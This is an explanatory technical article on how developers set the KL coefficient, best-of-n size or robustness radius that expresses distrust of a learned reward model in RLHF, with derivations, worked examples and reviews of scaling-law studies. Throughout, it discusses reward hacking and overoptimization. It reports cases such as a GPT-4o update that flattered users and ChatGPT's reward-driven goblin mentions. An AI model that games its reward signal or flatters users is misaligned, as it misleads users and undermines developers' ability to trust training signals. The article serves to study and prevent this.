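# How to Calibrate the Amount of Distrust Placed in a Learned Reward Model

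## Reward models, their errors and the settings that express distrust

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. Raters read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for raters during this training because raters are slow and expensive. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training draws far more responses than anyone could read. They also cite a 2022 result in which raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to one with 175 billion parameters that had no comparable training.

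The score is only a stand-in for human judgement, though, and a language model trained hard enough on it produces responses that score well but that people dislike. Most implementations therefore include a number that developers set higher the more they distrust the reward model. Training amplifies the reward model's mistakes if this number is too low, and the language model hardly improves on the one it started from if it is too high.

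### Fitting a score to comparisons

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), and it makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For each recorded comparison, developers compute the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice and adjust the network to lower the loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most reward models add no regularisation to this loss.

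Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model's scores to an average of zero before comparing the models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, stress a more awkward property: a reward model fitted this way provides no measure of uncertainty. A score of 2.0 based on a thousand similar comparisons therefore looks the same as one that is pure extrapolation.

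The language model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to each prompt x. The score it trains on is the proxy reward. The true reward is what people would want after full consideration, and nobody observes it directly.

### Why training finds the errors

A reward model is trained on raters' comparisons of responses, usually ones that the starting model wrote. A frozen copy of that starting model serves as the reference model, π_ref. The raters' choices have had a chance to correct the reward model on the kinds of response that π_ref often writes, but not on the kinds it almost never writes.

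Training then changes which responses appear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers have the model answer a prompt, rate the answers with the reward signals, and make the higher-rated answers more likely. This process does not distinguish responses that score high because they are good from responses that score high because the reward model overrates them. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models the learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and training selects for the whole sum. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features dominate the score. The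 size of the error therefore depends on the policy, and a reward model that is accurate for the current model can be badly wrong for the one that training produces next.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example of this mechanism. It traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to one reward signal, which developers had designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned such creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also grew in training samples that did not use the personality.

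In the other well-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The true reward had fallen, but the offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

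Overoptimization means training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong objective.

To study this without paying for large numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, holding back a tenth for validation. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. Because the gold model is also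 a network, this method can show where a proxy departs from the gold model but not where both depart from human judgments.

### Drift and the KL coefficient

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the reference model. Drift, the distance the policy has moved, is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when the policy often writes responses that the reference model almost never writes. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

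Drift can also be calculated for best-of-n, a method that involves no training. A developer samples n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The drift is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. The setting here is n, and a smaller n expresses more distrust of the reward model.

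In RLHF proper, developers subtract drift from the reward, with a weight β that they call the KL coefficient:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at each token and equals β times the difference in log-probability between the two models. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

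The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence from π to this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore the new distribution itself:

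π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as an idealised calculation, since nobody can enumerate every possible response and actual training only approximates the optimum. In this calculation, β is the lead in proxy reward that a developer requires before training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e, about 2.7. A lead of 2β multiplies them by 7.4. At β = 1, the multiplier equals the odds, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response. Any smaller β exaggerates the reward model's predictions. The meaning of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may not express the same trust in one project as in another.

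Developers' choices when they trust the reward support this reading. For mathematical reasoning, they can often replace the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) sets β to zero in that case, arguing that the penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a rule stays accurate however far the policy moves. *DAPO* (2025) also drops the penalty, but its reason is that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so the restraint is unnecessary.

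The penalty can do more than express distrust of the reward model. Lambert describes it partly as a way to keep a style that developers already like and to prevent repeated text or sudden switches of language. A developer might want some of that even with a perfect reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 study that varied β on a small language model, a larger β limited drift but also reduced exploration, because the penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, including the good ones.

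### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is good, B is somewhat worse, and C is bad, but the reward model greatly overrates it. The reference model writes A and B with probability 0.499 each and C with probability 0.002. The proxy rewards for A, B and C are 1.0, 0.7 and 2.0, and the true rewards are 1.0, 0.6 and −1.0. If developers test the reward model on pairs sampled from the reference model, C appears in only about four pairs in a thousand, so the error barely affects the measured accuracy.

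At β = 0.2 the solution multiplies A's probability by exp(5), B's by exp(3.5) and C's by exp(10). The products are 74.1, 16.5 and 44.1. Dividing each by their sum, 134.6, gives probabilities of 0.550, 0.123 and 0.327. The same steps at other values of β give the rest of the table.

| | A | B | C | Drift (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.796 |
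| β = 1 | 0.571 | 0.423 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.88 | 0.818 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.348 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.91 | 0.823 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.123 | 0.327 | 1.55 | 1.29 | 0.297 |

Training helps down to β = 0.5. Probability moves mostly from B to A, which the reward model ranks correctly, and C is still too rare to do much harm. The true reward peaks at about 0.825, near β = 0.6. At lower β, C becomes dominant because its reward lead of 1.0 over A multiplies its probability relative to A by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1 the policy produces C 99% of the time. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so it can't be used to detect the decline in true reward. Too much distrust also reduces the true reward. As β grows without limit, the policy returns to the reference model, with a true reward of 0.796, and the improvement from B to A is lost.

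Expected true reward follows the same pattern under best-of-n. It is 0.959 with n = 4, because four samples nearly always include A and hardly ever include C, but −0.73 with n = 1,000.

### Doubting the reward instead of restraining the policy

The KL coefficient leaves the proxy reward as it is and limits what the policy may do with it. Developers can also put the distrust into the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet start from an ambiguity set, the collection of all rewards that count as plausible given the learned one. For a single prompt, list the proxy rewards of all responses as a vector r. The set then holds every vector s that lies within a radius δ of it, and standard robust optimisation looks for the policy with the best worst case:

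maximise over π: the minimum of E_π[s] over all s with ‖s − r‖ ≤ δ

Pessimism means scoring a policy by a low plausible value of its reward instead of the best estimate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prefer instead to limit regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same plausible reward. If δ is too small, the set of plausible rewards excludes the true reward, and training just optimizes the policy for the proxy. If δ is too large, almost any ranking of the responses counts as plausible, and the reward model's real information is lost.

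In the three-response example, the true rewards lie 3.1 away from the proxy rewards, measured by the sum of absolute differences, and nearly all of that distance comes from C. With no drift penalty, a radius below 1 puts the whole policy on C, a radius between 1 and 1.6 splits it evenly between A and C, and a larger radius spreads it evenly over all three responses. The expected true rewards are −1, 0 and 0.2 respectively, so every radius does worse than keeping the reference model unchanged. This happens because δ limits how large the errors may be but does not indicate which responses are likely to have them, so a limit large enough to allow for C's error also allows for an equally large error in A.

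The drift penalty turns out to contain an ambiguity set of its own, and a better-placed one. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, proved that maximising reward under a KL penalty amounts to a game against an imagined opponent who may alter the rewards within limits. If c(y) is the amount by which the opponent cuts the reward of response y (negative if the opponent raises it), the limit is

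Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(c(y)/β) ≤ 1

A larger β permits larger cuts, so β sets the size of the set much as δ does. But the permitted cut also grows as a response becomes rarer under the reference model, so C can be cut the most. The formula also shows that β = 0.2 is too small in the example. The largest cut it allows against C is 0.2 · log 500, or 1.24, while the reward model's error on C is 3.0. A cut of 3.0 is possible only if β exceeds 0.48 and the opponent raises the rewards of A and B in exchange.

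The uncertainty penalty locates the errors by another route. It needs a mean score μ and a variance σ² for each response, which developers can get by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. The policy then trains on

μ(x, y) − λ · σ²(x, y)

Coste and colleagues proposed this rule in 2024 with λ as a free parameter. Hahami and colleagues show that λ should equal 1/(2β) if the uncertainty about a score follows a normal distribution and one coefficient governs both drift and pessimism about the reward. They add that these two roles are separate and need not share a coefficient. If λ is too small, the policy trains on little more than the average score, including its errors. If λ is too large, the policy avoids any response on which the reward models differ, even a good one.

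Suppose that in the example the reward models disagree about C, with a variance of 1, and agree about A and B. At β = 0.2 the formula gives λ = 2.5, which lowers C's reward from 2.0 to −0.5. The policy then almost never chooses C, and the expected true reward rises to 0.927, well above the best achievable by adjusting β alone. The penalty works here only because the variance is on C, the option whose reward is wrong. If every reward model makes the same mistake about C, the variance is zero and no λ helps. If instead the variance is 0.2 on A and zero on B, B ranks above A for any λ above 1.5.

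In the example, anyone can read the right setting off the table because it lists the true reward. A developer training a real model has the proxy reward, the drift and perhaps a variance, but not the true reward. What evidence should the developer use to choose the setting?

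## Choosing the KL coefficient by measuring where true reward peaks

The most direct way to choose β is to measure how true reward changes as the policy drifts. A developer saves copies of the policy at intervals during training, records how far each has drifted, and asks a trusted judge to score a sample of its responses. The judge can be a panel of raters, or a stronger model that is too slow or expensive to serve as the reward. If the scores rise and then fall, the developer keeps the highest-scoring copy, or retrains with a β chosen so that the policy finishes with the same drift.

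Measuring the peak doesn't require the developer to know what the reward model gets wrong. A measured fall in quality includes errors that nobody thought of, which a theoretical bound covers only if its assumptions allow them. Because there is only one number to choose, a modest set of measurements can be enough. Quality also changes slowly near its maximum, so missing the peak by a little makes little difference. The obvious weakness is that the judge's own mistakes affect the chosen setting.

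### Targets and published coefficients

Researchers at OpenAI were controlling drift directly before anyone had mapped where quality peaks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β vary to reach it. At each update they computed the relative error

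e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and +0.2

and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 · e. In one experiment the target was 8 nats. A measured drift of 9 nats then gives an error of 0.125 and raises β by 1.25%. The cut-off limits any single change to 2%, so β needs about 35 updates to double.

That can be too slow. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with such a controller using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The run started from β = 0.05, and the reward began to drop partway through. By then, the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

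The controller makes runs comparable, but the developer still has to choose the target, and Ziegler and colleagues had no rule for that. Published coefficients don't help much either. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except one set, in which they varied it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used 0.02 to train policies that write stories and 0.00003 to train some of the judges that compared those stories. These numbers come from different algorithms and reward scales, so a developer can't infer a typical level of distrust from them. Ziegler and colleagues did fix the scale, by adjusting their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1.

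### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues supplied the missing piece, a description of how quality depends on drift. They started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, with 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments. For both PPO and best-of-n, they plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the gold score starts at zero, its later values follow

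- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d)
- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore fit b on a few small reward models and estimate where true reward will peak with a larger one.

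Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

Two lines of calculus give the peaks. For reinforcement learning the slope of R is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a peak gain of b · exp(a/b − 1)

For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so

d = a/(2b), with a peak gain of a²/(4b)

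Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gain there is 1.79. If the developer instead estimates b as 0.36, which is 10% too low, the formula gives d = 5.92, or a KL of about 35 nats. Despite the much larger KL, the true gain at that point is 1.71, only about 5% below the maximum. The table repeats the calculation for other errors.

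| Estimate of b (true value 0.40) | Recommended KL (nats) | Share of the peak gain obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 171 | −21% |
| 0.32 | 70 | 70% |
| 0.36 | 35 | 95% |
| 0.40 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.44 | 13 | 98% |
| 0.48 | 9 | 93% |
| 0.52 | 6 | 89% |

Small errors in b lose little of the gain in either direction, but a large underestimate does more harm than a large overestimate. Overestimating b by 30% still yields 89% of the available gain, while underestimating it by 30% produces a policy worse than the reference model. So if b is uncertain, it is better to stop early. Best-of-n is less sensitive to these errors. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at a KL of 4 nats, or n of about 150. Underestimating b by 10% raises the chosen n to about 380 but loses just over 1% of the gain.

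The peak is also hard to locate because the curve is flat near its top. If the judge's scores have a variance of 1, distinguishing a gain of 1.79 from one of 1.71 by two standard errors takes more than 1,100 scored responses from each policy. That many scores are affordable from a model but expensive from people, and a developer who can't pay for them loses about 5% of the gain.

The developer can't safely reuse the KL at which true reward peaks when switching to another optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting the learned or the true reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour a lot. A peak at 20 nats under PPO therefore doesn't tell the developer which n to use in best-of-n. The peak is more stable within one method. A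 policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Extrapolation is risky too, because more than one formula can fit the same measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, did about as well. The two formulas give similar results over the measured range but can differ widely beyond it. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a quadratic in d fitted to the gains at KL values of 1 and 9 nats peaks at 7.7 nats instead of 20. A developer who stopped at 7.7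 nats would lose 8% of the gain, and training a little longer would have revealed the error. I think this is a reason to measure past the peak whenever the budget allows it.

 

### Penalty or early stopping

If one long run passes through every useful level of drift, a developer can train once with a small β and pick the best checkpoint afterwards, instead of training again for each β. This works only if a policy stopped early is as good as one held to the same drift by a larger penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying β with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. A larger β made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, so they described the penalty's effect on the gold score as akin to early stopping.

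Gao and colleagues were less sure of this equivalence than of their other results, with good reason. At equal KL, the penalised policies scored higher on the proxy but no higher on the gold model. In the comments on leogao's post announcing the paper, a reader pointed out that the two procedures must then produce different policies, which the gold model happens to rate equally. The reader added that the equivalence should fail for a very good proxy, since a higher proxy score would then mean a higher gold score as well. Gao and colleagues replied that they had no data on how much the two kinds of policy differed. They guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given KL, and that the extra steps do something odd. They had also seen the equivalence fail in other training settings, although it did reappear in other environments.

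PPO complicates the comparison further. It discourages large changes from one update to the next, which slows drift from the reference model even when β is zero, so the unpenalised runs were already under some restraint. Early stopping is still sensible to try first, because saving copies during a run takes almost no extra resources. But a developer who finds the best copy at 20 nats may get a different policy from a run whose β makes it settle at 20 nats.

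### How the peak moves with more data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold score, but they found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule for how much drift a given number of comparisons can support.

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and allows a drift of at most K nats.

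A policy can't collect high rewards without moving probability towards them, so the amount it drifts limits its gain over the reference model. For normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data impose a limit of their own. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a particular prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even the best of that many normal draws is expected to beat the average by no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together,

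gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows as log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats, so a developer who responded by dividing β by ten would badly overshoot the budget.

The rule describes how the budget grows but doesn't set its level, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody can look up. A developer would still have to find one peak by experiment and use the rule to adjust from there. The ceiling also doesn't show how much harm the extra drift does.

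To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n scored highest. With the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. Log M fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from √(log M) for that proxy, though they favoured √(log M) for the larger ones. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels.

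These fits describe how high the peak is, but a developer choosing β needs to know where it is. The fits also come from best-of-n sampling and from samples reweighted to imitate the ideal KL-penalised policy. Aouad and colleagues leave actual policy training and human preferences to future work.

### A sweep that did not reach its peak

Raychev and colleagues did train policies, and their results show how easily a search for β can stop too early. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write a verdict on which is better. The task was story writing, with a 32-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on Reddit votes as the gold model and smaller judges supplying the training signal. The policies learned by online direct preference optimization, in which the policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the update makes that one relatively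 more likely. β again controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

They tried β at 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The peak gold rating, on an Elo scale computed from pairwise contests, rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, although 0.02 scored slightly higher than 0.01. Since the best value was the lowest they tried, the true optimum could be lower still. Their other experiments used a default of 0.02, ten times the best value, which by this measure was too much distrust of the reward model.

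Other runs did show the rise and fall, and its timing depended on more than β. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that give only a verdict with judges that reason first. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. A larger policy may simply drift further per step, so these results don't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size. But the difference in timing means that a developer shouldn't reuse a small policy's stopping time for a large one.

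A developer also can't replace this measurement with the judge's accuracy on a fixed test set. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test set at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Even among checkpoints of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

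All of these peaks are based on scores from one learned judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy at its peak began with the same line. When a different model compared the best outputs of the two kinds of policy, it chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

### Predicting the curve from the reference model

Training a policy for every candidate β takes a lot of compute, and a formula can replace some of that training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to predict the gain in reward using only the reference model's responses.

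Let r be the proxy reward and q the trusted judge's score. The ideal policy for a given β multiplies the reference probability of each response by a weight, w = exp(r/β)/Z. Its average trusted score is therefore the reference model's average of q · w. The weights average to 1 under the reference model, so subtracting the reference model's own average of q leaves a covariance:

gain in q = Cov( q, exp(r/β)/Z ), over responses from the reference model

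A developer samples responses from the reference model and scores each one with both the proxy and the judge. The same scores then give the predicted gain for every β. They also give the drift, which is the ideal policy's average proxy reward divided by β, minus log Z. The result is a full curve of trusted quality against KL before any training. (The definition of the estimator in the paper attaches the names "gold" and "proxy" the other way round. For this purpose the proxy belongs in the exponential.)

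The derivative of the formula with respect to 1/β equals the covariance between q and r among the ideal policy's responses, averaged over prompts. Lowering β therefore raises the true reward as long as responses with higher proxy scores also tend to have higher trusted scores, and lowers it once that relation turns negative. In the three-response example above, the covariance reaches zero near β = 0.6, where the true reward peaks.

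The method needs a trusted score for every sampled response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the estimates typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though they needed more samples when β was small. A hundred prompts could require 100,000 trusted scores, which is too many for human raters on most budgets, but a stronger reward model can supply them.

The main danger is that a sample can miss rare responses that carry large weights. In the three-response example at β = 0.2, the overrated response C has a weight of 164, but the reference model writes it only once in 500 samples. A sample of 1,000 responses misses C about 14% of the time, and the estimate then predicts a true reward of 0.927 instead of the correct 0.297. A sample of 100 misses C 82% of the time. Averaging over many prompts helps, but the estimate is still least reliable at low β, where a developer most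 needs a warning. The convergence tests used one reward model as both r and q, so they did not examine cases where r and q disagree in this way.

The formula also describes a policy that real training may not reach. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to the predicted limit. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, stayed well below it at every KL tested, even after an extensive search over their settings. The predicted peak is therefore better as a starting point for a search over β than as a final answer, though it is more useful for best-of-n.

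### Choosing n from paired scores

The calculation is even simpler for best-of-n, because only the ranking of the proxy scores matters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm called HedgeTune.

First replace each proxy score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1, among the reference model's responses. Let q(u) be the average trusted score of responses at percentile u. The best of n samples has percentile density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected trusted score is

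V(n) = ∫ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, from 0 to 1

Treating n as a continuous number and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the peak:

∫ q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only above the percentile exp(−1/n), which is about 0.90 for n = 10. Raising n shifts weight from responses below that percentile to those above it. At the peak, this shift no longer increases expected true reward. HedgeTune estimates the integral from a set of responses with both proxy and true reward scores, numerically finds the n that makes it zero, and rounds that n to a whole number.

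As an example, let q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, so that quality rises with the proxy score up to about the 95th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The expected trusted score is then V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which peaks at exactly n = 10. It is 0.49 for a single sample, 0.82 at n = 10, 0.49 again at n = 100, and 0.09 at n = 1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a proxy they had made wrong only for its highest-scoring responses. The true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In that experiment, an ordinary search over settings was enough to find a good one. HedgeTune also works for a variant of best-of-n that sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If proxy scores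 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this variant drifts at most 0.007 nats further than the ideal KL-penalised policy with the same average proxy score. A developer can use this variant to try different strengths of optimisation by sampling, before training anything.

HedgeTune looks for a single root, which Khalaf and colleagues justify with a theorem that is too strong as stated. It says that for any bounded, non-negative trusted score, V(n) either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Adding a term to the worked case, so that q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, gives a counterexample. The trusted score is still bounded and non-negative, but V is 0.82 at n = 10, 0.18 at n = 1,000 and 0.91 at n = 100,000, so it turns twice. The proof applies a result about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that varies with n.

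Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that does hold. V(n) can't have more turning points than q(u). If q rises to one peak and then falls, V has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where another sample doesn't help. If q never falls, V never falls either. A developer therefore has to check the shape of q before trusting a single root.

Their analysis also shows that at n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from above the 99th percentile of reward model scores, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail where best-of-n uses it. They propose comparing the average trusted score in the top slice of the ranking with the average over all responses. If the top slice has the lower average, that is a sign that selection will do harm. Further up the ranking, the effect of selection depends on how the reward model's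 errors are distributed, and heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel the whole gain.

Gui and colleagues applied this to public data with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt, using correctness as the trusted score. Six of the 65 combinations of model and task had a negative difference in the top eighth of the ranking, all in code generation. One of these peaked at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. For three others, any selection made the results worse. Small details can also move the peak. On a set of mathematics problems, one reward model peaked at n = 64 when it saw both the question and the answer, but at n = 4 when it saw only the answer.

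They then chose a cap on n from half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised correctness by 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six with a negative difference. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy identified the combinations that needed a cap about as well, but it doesn't show which n to use.

Both HedgeTune and the cap require trusted scores paired with proxy scores, and a developer with 32 responses per prompt can only choose values of n up to 32. In the example where the curve turns twice, a pool of 1,000 responses would show the fall after n = 10 but not the later recovery. Similarly, a curve that is still rising at the edge of the pool may turn down just beyond it.

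## Deriving the radius from the preference data

Choosing β from a measured peak requires a trusted judge, which a developer may not have. One alternative is to set the radius δ of the ambiguity set to the smallest value for which the set contains the true reward with a stated probability, such as 95%. Developers fit the reward model to a finite sample of comparisons, and statisticians have standard ways to calculate how far such a fit may be from the truth. A developer can therefore calculate δ from the preference data and the confidence level before training any policy.

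A confidence level means the same thing in every project, whereas the meaning of β changes with the scale of the scores. The radius shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons, so distrust falls as the evidence grows. The calculation can also allow for larger errors on responses that the data cover poorly, which a single limit on all errors can't do.

### An ellipsoid around the fitted reward

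Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked this out for RLHF in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). In a language model, the features might be the outputs of the last hidden layer. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula by maximum likelihood gives an estimate of the weights, θ̂. The ambiguity set then holds every θ whose predictions stay close to those of θ̂ on the recorded comparisons:

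average over comparisons of [(θ − θ̂) · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))]² ≤ δ²

So δ is a typical error in a predicted score difference. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that many comparisons have tested and long in the others. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − α if

δ = (c/κ) · √((d + log(1/α)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and κ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the score differences that the developer considers possible. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the calculation stable. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the radius. The confidence level matters much less. Raising it from 95% to 99.9% has the same effect as adding four features.

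Pessimistic maximum likelihood picks the policy with the best worst case over this ellipsoid. A policy's worst case is its estimated advantage over a fixed baseline minus δ · h(π), where h(π) is large when the policy relies on differences between responses that the comparisons rarely tested.

The three-response example from the first section shows how much the shape matters. Suppose raters compare pairs sampled from the reference model, which is also the baseline. Then h is 0.71 for a policy that always writes A. It is 15.8 for one that always writes C, because only about four pairs in a thousand include C. The smallest ellipsoid that contains the true rewards has δ = 0.20. With that radius, the pessimistic policy writes A about 98% of the time and C about 2%, for an expected true reward of 0.96. The best β gave only 0.825, and the ball of equal errors never beat the reference model.

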